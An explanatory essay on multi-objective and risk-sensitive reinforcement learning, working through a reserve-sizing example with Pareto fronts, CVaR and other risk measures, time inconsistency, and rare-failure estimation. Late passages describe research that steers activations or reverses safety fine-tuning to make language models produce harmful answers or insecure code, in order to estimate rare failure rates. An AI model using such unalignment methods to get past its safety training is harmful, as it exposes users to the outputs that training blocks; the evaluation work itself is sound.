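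The agent can do better on both measures by mixing no protection and full protection than by using partial protection. If it uses each on half of its days, its average reward is 7.5 and a failure goes uncontained half the time. Once an agent may mix policies like this, the front has no inward bends, as Luo and Pappas show for long-run averages. Weights can then reach every point on the front, but Qiu, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that weights may give poor control over which point the agent ends up with. In the running example, for instance, every mixture of three and four units has the same score at a weight of exactly 2.5.

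Alternating between protected and unprotected days is acceptable when there are many days to average over, the owner can survive a failure on any of them, and the same people share the benefits and the risks. It also requires that nobody can time a failure for an unprotected day, so it is unsuitable against an attacker who can watch the schedule. It makes no sense for a single space mission, and it would be hard to justify to customers whose orders fell on unprotected days.

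If the agent has to do the same thing every day, Tchebycheff scalarisation can find the middle option. It starts from an ideal point made up of the best value of each objective, which here means a reward of 10 and no chance of an uncontained failure. It then minimises the largest weighted gap from that ideal:

score = max[w₁(10 − R), w₂P],

where P is the chance that a failure goes uncontained. The table compares it with a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on reward and 5 on failure in both cases.

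| Protection | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Tchebycheff (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Partial | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Full | 5 | 5 |

With the same numbers, partial protection comes first under Tchebycheff, for any failure weight between 3 and about 7.1, but last under the other measure. However, if the agent may split its days evenly between no protection and full protection, and the formula is applied to the averages, the largest gap is 2.5 and alternation wins again. A designer who wants the same protection every day has to require it separately.

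### Learning on fronts that bend inwards

Tchebycheff scores are hard to train on because only the objective with the largest gap affects each update. When a different objective takes the lead, the direction of learning can change abruptly. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the maximum with

μ log Σ exp(gapᵢ/μ),

where each gap already includes its weight. If μ is tiny, this is almost the same as the maximum. As μ grows, it behaves more and more like a weighted sum, which is easier to train on but misses the inward bends.

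Studies from 2026 report mixed results with this approach. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, adjust μ during training, raising it when the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions. They trained a robot to search an area while limiting its exposure, and report that their method found good policies that weighted sums missed. Ambadkar and colleagues tried a similar formula and several other non-linear ones within PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and all of them made training unstable. They found no setting that was both stable and better than a weighted sum. These results may be compatible, since Murillo-González and colleagues adapt the smoothing and apply it at a different stage of training.

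We can't conclude much about rare disasters from either result. Murillo-González and colleagues rescale each objective between the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training. A disaster that hasn't happened yet can't affect that scale, and when one does happen, it will make all the earlier differences in that objective look small.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about lumpy resources with their resource-allocation benchmark, *GraphAllocBench*. Smooth Tchebycheff was more robust than weighted sums to inward bends in the front, but it still had trouble when the front was also broken into separate pieces. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until the agent had produced more than five units. The agent often produced too few, which used up resources for no reward. An agent learning to build a reserve that works only when complete could fail in the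 same way.

### Protection first, then reward

Under a strict priority rule, the agent picks the option with the highest reward among those that meet a protection threshold. Protection beyond the threshold doesn't count. With a maximum shortfall of 0.5 in the running example, four and five units both qualify, and the agent holds four because that yields more reward. Nobody has to decide how much reward a failure is worth, which is attractive when the failure could injure someone. However, tiny changes in the threshold can greatly reduce reward. Tightening the maximum shortfall from 0.2 to 0.19 forces the agent to hold a fifth unit, which reduces reward by 1 a day.

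The rule can also go badly wrong when an agent applies it one step at a time. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a spaceship that must deliver cargo to another planet and return with the payment as quickly as possible, with at least an 88% chance of success. In each direction, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, a slower indirect route always succeeds, and a teleporter is instant but works only 85% of the time.

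The best fixed plan is to go out directly and come back indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. A standard learning method works backwards from the end and misses it:

1. At the far planet, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success. That passes the 88% test, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent chooses it.
2. At home, the agent now expects to return directly. If it also goes out directly, its overall chance of success is only 81%, and the teleporter is worse.
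3. Only the indirect route out still passes, so the agent goes out indirectly and returns directly.

This plan also succeeds 90% of the time, but it takes 19.9 units of time. The better plan dominates it.

An agent at the far planet has already survived the outward trip, and although it can measure the energy it used, nothing in its record shows that it took a 10% risk to get there. If it went out directly, the return trip would need a success rate of 0.88/0.90, or about 98%, to meet the overall requirement. Ignoring risks already taken can also make an agent overconfident on a long task. If five steps in a row each have an 88% chance of success, every step passes the test, but the whole task succeeds only 53% of the time.

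In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) tested several remedies on the spaceship problem. Redesigning the rewards and giving the agent statistics from its earlier runs both helped, but neither made it find the right plan every time. Committing to a complete plan at the start solved the problem in principle, but large tasks have too many possible plans for this to be practical. Vamplew and colleagues suggest methods that evaluate whole policies instead of judging each step in isolation. They also show that a random mixture of two plans can beat the best fixed plan on both speed and success, but add that many users would prefer more consistent results.

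### Average outcomes and single outcomes

The spaceship's 88% requirement applies to its average over many trips. A designer could instead score each trip separately and then average the scores. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, write the two approaches as

score of the average outcome = u(E[G]),

average of the scores = E[u(G)],

where G is everything that one run produces, E takes the average over runs, and u is the scoring function. If u is a weighted sum, the two approaches select the same policy. With any other scoring function, they may not.

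Suppose a single losing day puts the owner in the running example out of business. A day then scores 1 if its total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The average daily return is positive for every reserve from zero to five units, so scoring the average outcome gives all six options a 1. Averaging the daily scores gives 0.995 with no reserve, 0.999 with four units and 1 with five. These small differences add up, and the chance of getting through 365 days without a loss is about 16% with no reserve, 69% with four units and 100% with five. The owner should hold five units, even though four earn more on average.

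Scoring the average outcome suits an organisation that can pool many runs, such as a company that processes thousands of videos a day. Scoring each run's outcome separately and then averaging those scores suits a case where one outcome matters by itself, such as a patient's treatment. Mertens and colleagues add a further case, in which each moment needs its own score before anything is added up. For example, many light bumps to a car are not equivalent to one violent impact.

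In their experiment, an agent assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to toxic substances over a 30-day month. When the agent scored each whole month and then averaged the scores, it rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly exposure limit. When it averaged the outcomes first and then scored the average, it protected two workers and left most of the exposure to the least experienced one. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each approach and only three random seeds, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

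An expected-cost limit is also an average, so many small shortfalls can count the same as one ruinous shortfall, and an agent can meet the limit by alternating between full protection and none. To give extra weight to the worst cases, the designer needs a score that depends on individual outcomes or their distribution, such as conditional value at risk, which can be used as an objective or a limit.

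### Letting a person choose

The remaining method is to compute the Pareto front and have someone choose a point on it. In the running example, a manager who can't say whether shortfall deserves a weight of 2 or 4 can still decide whether to give up 1 in daily reward to reduce the shortfall from 0.6 to 0.2. The choice also stays open to discussion, whereas people may never revisit a weight set inside a reward function.

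Combining objectives into one is worth the effort only if they conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better agent harnesses, the software that lets a language model act as an agent. The search uses Tchebycheff scores, but on one benchmark early rounds produced only two harnesses that no other harness dominated. By the final round, one harness was best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off to settle.

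When there is a conflict, a common way to build the menu is to solve the problem repeatedly with evenly spaced weights, but this can leave large gaps. In the running example, weights of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 produce reserves of zero, three, four, five, five and five units, so the manager never sees the options of holding one or two. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) measures the distance between the solutions found so far and chooses new weights to space the solutions evenly. Its guarantees apply to smooth fronts that can be fully traced by varying the weights, so the method doesn't recover options where the front bends inward.

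People may also want to change the balance between reward and reserves while the agent is working. Liao and colleagues give the example of a drone fleet in a disaster area, which should respond quickly while rescuers are looking for survivors but may later need to save energy to stay in the air. A standard Lagrangian method fixes one energy budget during training and needs retraining for another. Their scheduler takes the desired balance as an input and subtracts the energy actually used from the remaining budget. Switching to a new balance takes 0.41 seconds of computing. In a simulated test where flying became 50% more expensive in energy partway through, the fleet still finished within 0.6% of its energy budget.

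## Choosing a risk measure

A risk measure is a formula that turns an option's possible losses and their probabilities into one number, and the agent picks the option with the lowest number.

In the running example, let L be the gap between the day's return and the 10 that the agent would earn with no reserve and no failure:

L = r + 600 × max(D − r, 0).

With four units in reserve, L is 4 almost every day and 604 on one day in 1,000. With no reserve, L is 0 on 199 days in 200 and between 600 and 3,000 on the remaining day. Six common measures rank these options differently.

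| Measure | Formula | What it ignores | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E[L] | How widely losses vary around the average | 4 |
| 99% value at risk (VaR) | Smallest x with P(L > x) ≤ 0.01 | The size of losses above x | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the worst 5% | (1/0.05) ∫ VaRᵤ du, for u from 0 to 0.05 | Differences among the other 95% of outcomes | 5 |
| Spectral measure, half on the average and half on the worst 5% | ∫ φ(u) VaRᵤ du, for u from 0 to 1 | Nothing entirely, but someone must choose the weights φ | 5 |
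| Entropic measure, θ = 0.002 | (1/θ) log E[exp(θL)] | Nothing entirely, but θ is hard to interpret | 5 |
| Worst case | max L | All probabilities | 5 |

Here VaRᵤ is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability no more than u, so the 99% VaR is VaR₀.₀₁.

Expected loss gives four units, the same answer as the marginal rule. Its weakness, according to *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023), is that the best strategy may accept any amount of risk for a tiny gain in the average.

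The 99% VaR fails here because it ignores the worst 1% of days, and failures happen on only 0.5% of days. It is 0 with no reserve and rises by 1 with each unit in reserve, so minimising it means holding no reserve, even if a missing unit caused a loss of 600 million. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) makes the same objection to VaR as a criterion for engineering design. The result also depends on the period. Over a year, the chance of at least one failure is 84%, so the 99% VaR of yearly loss does take failures into account. An agent that keeps the same reserve all year and minimises this yearly VaR should hold five units.

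CVaR averages the losses beyond the chosen level. In the example, the worst 5% of days consist of the 0.5% with a failure and another 4.5% that are ordinary. With four units in reserve, the remaining risk adds 0.001 × 600 / 0.05 = 12 to that average, which brings the CVaR to 16. The CVaR is 5 with five units in reserve and 180 with none.

A spectral measure averages over all outcomes but never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) developed it to express an investor's own aversion to risk. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) explains that every such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. In the running example, moving 4% of the weight from the average to the worst 5% of outcomes is enough to justify a fifth unit. The theory gives little help in choosing the weights. *Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) points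 out that earlier work left open which weights were admissible.

The entropic measure gives larger losses exponentially more weight. At θ = 0.002, a loss of 600 has a weight of about 3 and a loss of 3,000 a weight of about 400, compared with 1 for no loss. Halving θ to 0.001 brings the best reserve back to four. The right θ also depends on the units, so an owner who switches from dollars to cents has to divide it by 100.

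The worst case depends entirely on which failures are listed. If a one-in-a-billion failure could require ten units, the agent would have to hold all ten in reserve and earn nothing. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) similarly criticizes methods that plan for the worst plausible scenario because they may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one.

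### What coherence adds

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues published four axioms for measuring financial risk. A measure that satisfies them all is coherent. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) explains them roughly as follows:

- Monotonicity: higher losses mean higher risk.
- Translation: adding a certain loss of 1 adds 1 to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
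- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR violates the last one. Suppose an operator runs three agents like the one in the example, with no reserves and independent failures. The 99% VaR of each is 0, but the chance that at least one fails is about 1.5%, so the 99% VaR of all three is 1,200. The operator could make the measured risk disappear by reporting each agent separately. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes the same incentive for companies, which could split up to reduce their measured risk. CVaR doesn't have this problem. For the worst 1% of days, it is 900 for each agent and about 2,290 for all three, less than the sum of 2,700.

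CVaR also gives no credit for diversification when losses always rise and fall together. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls this combination of properties intuitive, and it suits reserves for failures that share a cause. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues that robots should likewise use measures that satisfy explicit axioms, and warns that several popular measures have pitfalls.

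But coherence alone doesn't favour CVaR over expected loss or the worst case, since both are coherent too. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) narrows the choice with an axiom called concentration aversion, roughly a dislike of positions whose worst losses coincide. This axiom leaves only measures built from the average and CVaR, and adding three standard axioms leaves only CVaR. The axioms don't determine how much of the tail to average.

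### The tail level is a price

If a missing unit costs 60 instead of 600, holding the first unit prevents an expected loss of 0.3 but costs 1, so minimizing expected loss means holding no reserve. Minimizing CVaR can lead to almost any reserve size, depending on the share of outcomes it covers.

| Share of worst outcomes | Implied cost of a missing unit | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected loss) | 60 | 0 |
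| 50% | 120 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 2 |
| 10% | 600 | 4 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 5 |

The middle column follows from the formula. As long as every failure day falls within the worst share α, CVaR equals

r + (expected cost of shortfall)/α.

Averaging over the worst 10% therefore has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the penalty for a missing unit by ten. More generally, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) notes that CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad outcome by as much as 1/α.

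At a cost of 60 per missing unit, an agent without a reserve earns an average of 9.1 a day, and one with a reserve of five units earns 5. An owner who chooses the worst 5% therefore gives up 4.1 a day to avoid failures that could each have cost at most 300 in missing units. This may be justified if, for example, the figure of 60 omits harm to customers, but 5% shouldn't be chosen just because it is a round number. A designer can check a proposed tail level by dividing the stated cost by α and asking whether anyone would defend the result as the true cost.

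### Why a whole run is harder to score

These calculations cover a single day. An agent that makes a series of decisions usually needs a low CVaR for the whole run, and it can't achieve this by minimising CVaR afresh at each decision. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows why with a small example that uses the worst 10% of outcomes. The agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%.

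1. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the runs that reach the junction. The gamble averages 0.7 there, so the agent plans to gamble.
2. At the junction, the agent recalculates using only the outcomes that remain. The worst 10% of the gamble is now −2, so it takes the certain 0 and abandons its plan.

Some risk measures can lead an agent to abandon its plan partway through, even though it has learned nothing that the plan didn't already allow for. Researchers call this time inconsistency. According to *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), a consistent decision-maker who considers one option less risky than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow also considers it less risky today.

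One remedy is a nested measure, which applies CVaR at each step to the CVaR calculated for the next step. The agent then keeps to its plans, but the repeated use of CVaR compounds its caution. In a variant of Gagne and Dayan's example, it accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

The entropic measure avoids the problem without nesting. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that it obeys a Bellman equation, the rule that lets an agent work backwards from the end of a task, so one policy remains optimal at every later stage. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a proof that the entropic measure is the only one consistent over time within a broad class of measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses. Discounting complicates the choice. In an example from *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*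 (2023), where each period counts half as much as the one before, a risk-averse decision-maker starts with a gamble that averages 1.4 and later switches to one that averages 2, because the later stakes are smaller and the risk matters less.

### Remembering the loss so far

CVaR of a whole run becomes manageable with another way to write it:

CVaR = min over b of { b + E[max(L − b, 0)]/α },

where L is now the total loss over the run and b is a threshold. The agent can proceed as follows:

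1. Fix a threshold b.
2. Find the policy with the smallest expected loss beyond b. This is an ordinary average, but the agent must know how much it has already lost, so the running loss becomes part of the state.
3. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the best result.

In Gagne and Dayan's example, the best threshold is a return of 1. At the junction, the gamble falls short of that by 0.3 on average and the guaranteed return of 0 falls short by 1, so the agent gambles as planned. If it had already earned 3 on the way, neither choice could take its total below 1, so it would have no preference. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits the idea to 2011 work by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott. Farhi uses a similar trick to maximise the chance of reaching a threshold.

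Ties like the one after earning 3 are common because improvements beyond the threshold don't raise CVaR. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR and uses expected value to choose among them. Without a tie-breaker, an agent could give up routine reward for no extra protection.

This indifference also slows learning. Methods that improve a policy directly from sampled runs give no weight to runs above the estimated threshold, which *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) calls "blindness to success". At a tail level of 5%, the agent learns nothing from about 95% of its experience. Mistakes in the data also matter more. Ni and Lai study agents that learn rewards from human comparisons, some of which an attacker has reversed. The attack's contribution to their bound on lost performance grows in proportion to 1/α.

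### A shortcut that gives the wrong answer

Because the running loss can take any value, tracking it makes the problem much larger. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed storing the current risk level instead, which is the share of remaining outcomes that belong to the tail and always lies between 0 and 1. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the level would rise from 10% at the start to 100% at the junction. With this method, one calculation would produce the best policy for every tail level, and many later algorithms relied on the method.

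*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case where the method fails. An agent starts at site A or site B with equal probability. Site B gives a reward of 10. At site A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. The agent aims to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes.

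If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half consists of all the runs that begin at A, which average 0. If it gambles, the worst half contains every −50 and some of the 10s, and averages −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method returns 4, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

The method finds the worst half of outcomes by trying different splits of the tail between the two sites, with the agent taking the best action for each split. A real agent has to commit to one way of acting at A, and that choice determines the worst half of its outcomes.

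In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the error to inconsistent risk levels. In a version of the example with a third action, the method returns a policy that takes the certain outcome at A only if the risk level is 0.5 or lower. The worst half of that policy's outcomes all begin at A, so the correct risk level there is 1, but at that level the policy would choose a different action. Because no risk level meets both conditions, the calculation overstates how safe the policy is.

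They also prove that a better algorithm cannot fix the approach in general. In the same example, the best policies for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% all reach A with a risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target level. The flaw doesn't affect methods that store the running loss, or the evaluation of a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. Hau and colleagues report that a similar shortcut works for VaR, which makes VaR easier to optimise in this way, although it ignores the size of the worst losses.

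### Spreading the feedback over the run

With the running loss in the state, the standard method gives the agent no feedback until the run ends. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve this by rewarding each step for its effect on the excess loss. Let z be the balance left before the agent reaches its threshold, and r the reward from the next step. The new reward is

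max(−z, 0) − max(−(z + r), 0),

the overdraft before the step minus the overdraft after it.

Suppose the agent can lose 5 without penalty and then loses 3, 4 and 1, ignoring discounting. Its balance goes from 5 to 2, −2 and −3. The older method gives feedback of 0, 0 and −3. The new one gives 0, −2 and −1, which has the same total but shows which steps caused the shortfall. The change also guarantees that the calculation converges to the right answer from any bounded starting estimate. The older method could settle on a value of zero everywhere, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between actions.

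Muni and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a goal. The robot gets a penalty of 1 for the fuel used in each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They divided the possible balances into 5,000 levels and trained with ten random seeds. Then they ran each policy 10,000 times, with tail levels from 1% to 100%.

As the tail level fell, the robot entered fewer craters and took a longer, safer route. At low levels it had a better CVaR than a robot trained to maximise the average. The version of the algorithm that knew the probabilities in advance agreed closely with the version that learned from experience, except at levels between 50% and 60%, where the robot was switching to the longer route.

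A single training run covers every tail level, with each level corresponding to a different starting balance. This does not contradict Godbout and Durand's result, which concerns agents that store a risk level.

The experiment shows that the method works on a small problem, but the main tests don't measure how much faster it learns than the older method. All the tests used tables of values, not neural networks. The upper bound on the error from rounding the balance grows in proportion to 1/α, so optimizing for the worst 1% of outcomes requires a grid 100 times as fine as optimizing for the average does for the same guarantee.

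### A test on insurance reserves

Insurers set aside money for claims they haven't yet paid, and they can become insolvent if this reserve is too small. In *Adaptive Insurance Reserving via CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes*, Dong (2025) trained an agent to adjust such reserves by up to 10% at each step. The agent observed its current reserve, the losses so far, their volatility, recent breaches of a solvency floor and the state of the economy. Training moved from calm conditions to a simulated recession.

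Despite the title, CVaR isn't a hard constraint in this study. It is one of four penalties in the reward:

- 5 times the current shortfall
- 8 times the average of the worst recent shortfalls
- 1 times the gap between reserves and losses, in either direction
- 10 for each breach of the solvency floor

The second penalty covers the worst 5–10% of the last 1,024 shortfalls. When claims are more volatile, that share is smaller and the floor is higher. Dong compared the agent with three standard actuarial methods, using data from two lines of American insurance and simulated economic shocks. In the table, CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of shortfalls, on a normalised scale.

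| Method | Workers' compensation: CVaR | Breaches of the floor | Other liability: CVaR | Breaches of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | 1.22 | 8% | 1.35 | 14% |
| Bornhuetter–Ferguson | 1.18 | 6% | 1.30 | 11% |
| Bootstrap chain ladder | 1.15 | 5% | 1.26 | 9% |
| Trained agent | 0.98 | 1% | 0.91 | 2% |

Breaches in the liability line fell from 14% with chain ladder to 2% with the agent, which is a factor of seven, not the more than an order of magnitude that Dong reports. The agent also scored best on capital efficiency, which measures how closely reserves match losses. Under the most severe fixed shock, its breach rates rose to 4% and 5%.

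These improvements are large, but CVaR may not have caused them. The agent trained on penalties that closely match the test's measures and could respond to the economy, while the actuarial methods ignored both the economy and the floor. A fairer test would train the same agent without the CVaR penalty. That penalty may have a weak effect on any single decision, because it depends mostly on shortfalls that have already happened. The agent's reserves also averaged only 97% and 95% of losses, which is odd because its penalty for a shortfall is at least six times its penalty for an excess of the same size.

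Dong also found that raising the CVaR level from 90% to 95% cut breaches from 3% to 1% and slightly improved capital efficiency. A stricter floor cut breaches further, to 0.5%, but reduced efficiency from 0.88 to 0.84. Dong recommends choosing the CVaR level and the floor based on the firm's tolerance for risk, then keeping them fixed instead of tuning them for better scores.

### Honest costs or a tail measure

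The main alternative to a tail measure is to state every cost accurately and maximise expected utility, the average of a score that reflects how good or bad each outcome is for the owner. The owner can still be risk-averse. Suppose again that a missing unit costs 60, but that the business closes if a day's total falls below −200, which costs another 20,000. With no reserve, closure happens on two days in 1,000 and costs 40 a day on average. Two units are enough to prevent it and give the highest expected return, 7.64 a day. An owner using CVaR of the worst 20% would also choose two units at a cost of 60, but only the expected-utility calculation shows why two is the right number.

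Supporters of expected utility can also appeal to the independence axiom. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) illustrates it with a driver who prefers route X to route Y. A chance that the driver will have to take route Z either way shouldn't change that preference. CVaR violates this axiom in Gagne and Dayan's example. At the junction, the agent prefers a certain 0 to the gamble, but if both options come with a 90% chance of receiving 2 instead, it prefers the gamble. CVaR's time inconsistency comes from giving up the independence axiom, so it is more than a computing problem.

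Critics reply that people often violate the axiom too, as the economist Maurice Allais showed, but an agent's designer need not copy human inconsistencies. Rigter offers a better defence of tail measures, arguing that passengers and regulators are unlikely to be reassured that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes. They want to know how it behaves in unlikely situations, which an average can hide. It may also be impossible to agree on a cost for a death or a long power cut, in which case "honest costs" are someone's guess. CVaR still needs that guess, because it multiplies whatever cost the designer has entered, and it still relies on probabilities that are hard to estimate for rare failures.

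*Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) distinguishes the purposes of expected utility and CVaR. Expected utility ranks outcomes by how much people value them, while CVaR suits guarantees about the tail, and a designer can limit CVaR while pursuing another objective. In the original example, with a cost of 600, suppose the owner requires the CVaR of the worst 5% to be no more than 20. Four and five units both meet this limit, and four earns more on average. If the limit is 10, only five units meet it, and the average return falls by 0.4 a day.

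A hard limit on CVaR still implies a trade-off between return and harm, although people who prefer hard limits argue that some harms should not be accepted for any reward. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) shows that someone who maximises expected return under a CVaR limit behaves as if they had a particular degree of loss aversion. The practical advantage of a limit is that a regulator can set it and check compliance without first having to agree with the operator on how to value the harm from each failure.

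## Estimating rare failures and testing the reserve

To size a reserve, a designer needs to know how often failures happen and how much of the reserve each one would use, but the agent's records may contain no failures at all. A clean record still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If the daily rate is p, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark for AI agents, uses it to plan tests. Showing that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs, for example, takes a few hundred runs without any damage.

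In the running example, failures happen on one day in 200, and a 200-day record has a 37% chance of showing none. The table gives four ways to interpret such a record, the reserve each leads to, and the return the agent would earn.

| Reading of 200 clean days | Daily failure rate | Units in reserve | True daily return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so no risk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average estimate, Jeffreys prior | 1 in 402 | 2 | 4.4 |
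| Average estimate, uniform prior | 1 in 202 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.015 | 5 | 5 |

A prior is an assumption about which rates are plausible before any data arrive. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near zero. An agent that maximises expected return should use an average estimate, because its expected loss is proportional to the failure rate. But both priors are standard, and 200 clean days are too few to determine whether the reserve should be two units or four. The upper bound is a cautious alternative. Using it here gives up 0.4 a day, whereas assuming zero risk from the clean record gives up 4.4. The bound also falls as clean days accumulate. It supports a reserve of four units after 360 clean days, but doesn't support dropping the reserve until 1,800, or almost five years.

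All this assumes that future days will resemble the clean ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that audits don't test such assumptions, and that an agent's safety certificate can change substantially when the assumptions change. Published failure rates of zero can be even harder to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which covers how AI developers report such results, explains that 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't establish that no failures occurred. Four failures in 10,000 runs, for example, would also round to 0.0%.

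### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. A team that tests until it gets 300 clean runs in a row will eventually get them at any failure rate below 100%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure, and this bound stays valid no matter when the team stops.

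The classic estimate of this chance, named after Good and Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs revealed 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimate is 0.5%. Li and colleagues' method works like a series of bets:

1. For each candidate rate u, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than u.
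2. A run without a new kind multiplies the stake by 1 + λu, where λ is the share wagered. A new kind multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u).
3. If the true rate is u or more, the gambler gains nothing on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.
4. When a stake does reach 20, the tester rules out that rate.

With u = 0.015 and λ = 1, the stake passes 20 after 202 runs without a new kind of failure, almost exactly the number the rule of three requires. The full method spreads the stake over many values of λ and many starting times, so that new kinds of failure found in the first few days don't ruin every bet. This takes some extra testing, but the team can look at the results after every run.

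On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues bounded the rate of new kinds of failure more tightly than a Good–Turing method corrected for repeated looks at the data. The basic version of their method requires test tasks drawn from the same mix as real use, but an extension handles known differences. Sizing a reserve still requires an estimate of severity, because the bound limits how often a new kind of failure appears, not how many units it will require.

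### Making failures common on purpose

With a simulator, a tester doesn't have to wait for failures. Importance sampling makes them common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a proposal, a version of the system in which failures happen more often.
2. Run n trials of the proposal and record the loss f(xᵢ) in each.
3. Weight each loss by p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), the trial's probability in the real system divided by its probability under the proposal.
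4. Average the results:

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the agent in the running example holds four units, and the tester wants to estimate the expected daily loss from failures that demand five. Simulating 1,000 days at the natural failure rate produces about one such day, and 37% of the time it produces none. If the tester raises the failure rate to one in two, about 100 of the 1,000 days demand a fifth unit. Each failure then has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, which gives the correct estimate of 100 × 600 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.6. The typical error is about 9%, compared with 100% at the natural rate.

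This calculation assumes the one-in-200 rate rather than estimating it. For language models, the rate can be estimated with the help of token probabilities, which software can read directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The researchers estimate these small probabilities by shifting the model's internal activations towards harmful answers and reweighting the results, which matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

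*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's weights instead. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

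### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose a fifth unit is needed only during storms. Storms happen on one day in 1,000, but the tester's proposal produces them on one day in 100,000. In 99% of 1,000-day simulations, no storm appears and the estimated loss is zero. In nearly all the rest, one storm appears with a weight of 100, and the estimated loss is 60, when the true value is 0.6. Almost every estimate is therefore far off, even though the average over many simulations is correct.

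Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found the same pattern in practice in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They took a model fine-tuned to write secure code, then reversed that change and exaggerated the reversal until security flaws became common. In one task, the amplified sample contained none of the flawed programs from the reference sample, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. In another, one rare program dominated the estimate and raised it to 11 times the true rate. Yang and colleagues explain that a tester can't detect this from the weights alone, because the proposal hardly ever produces the failures with the largest weights.

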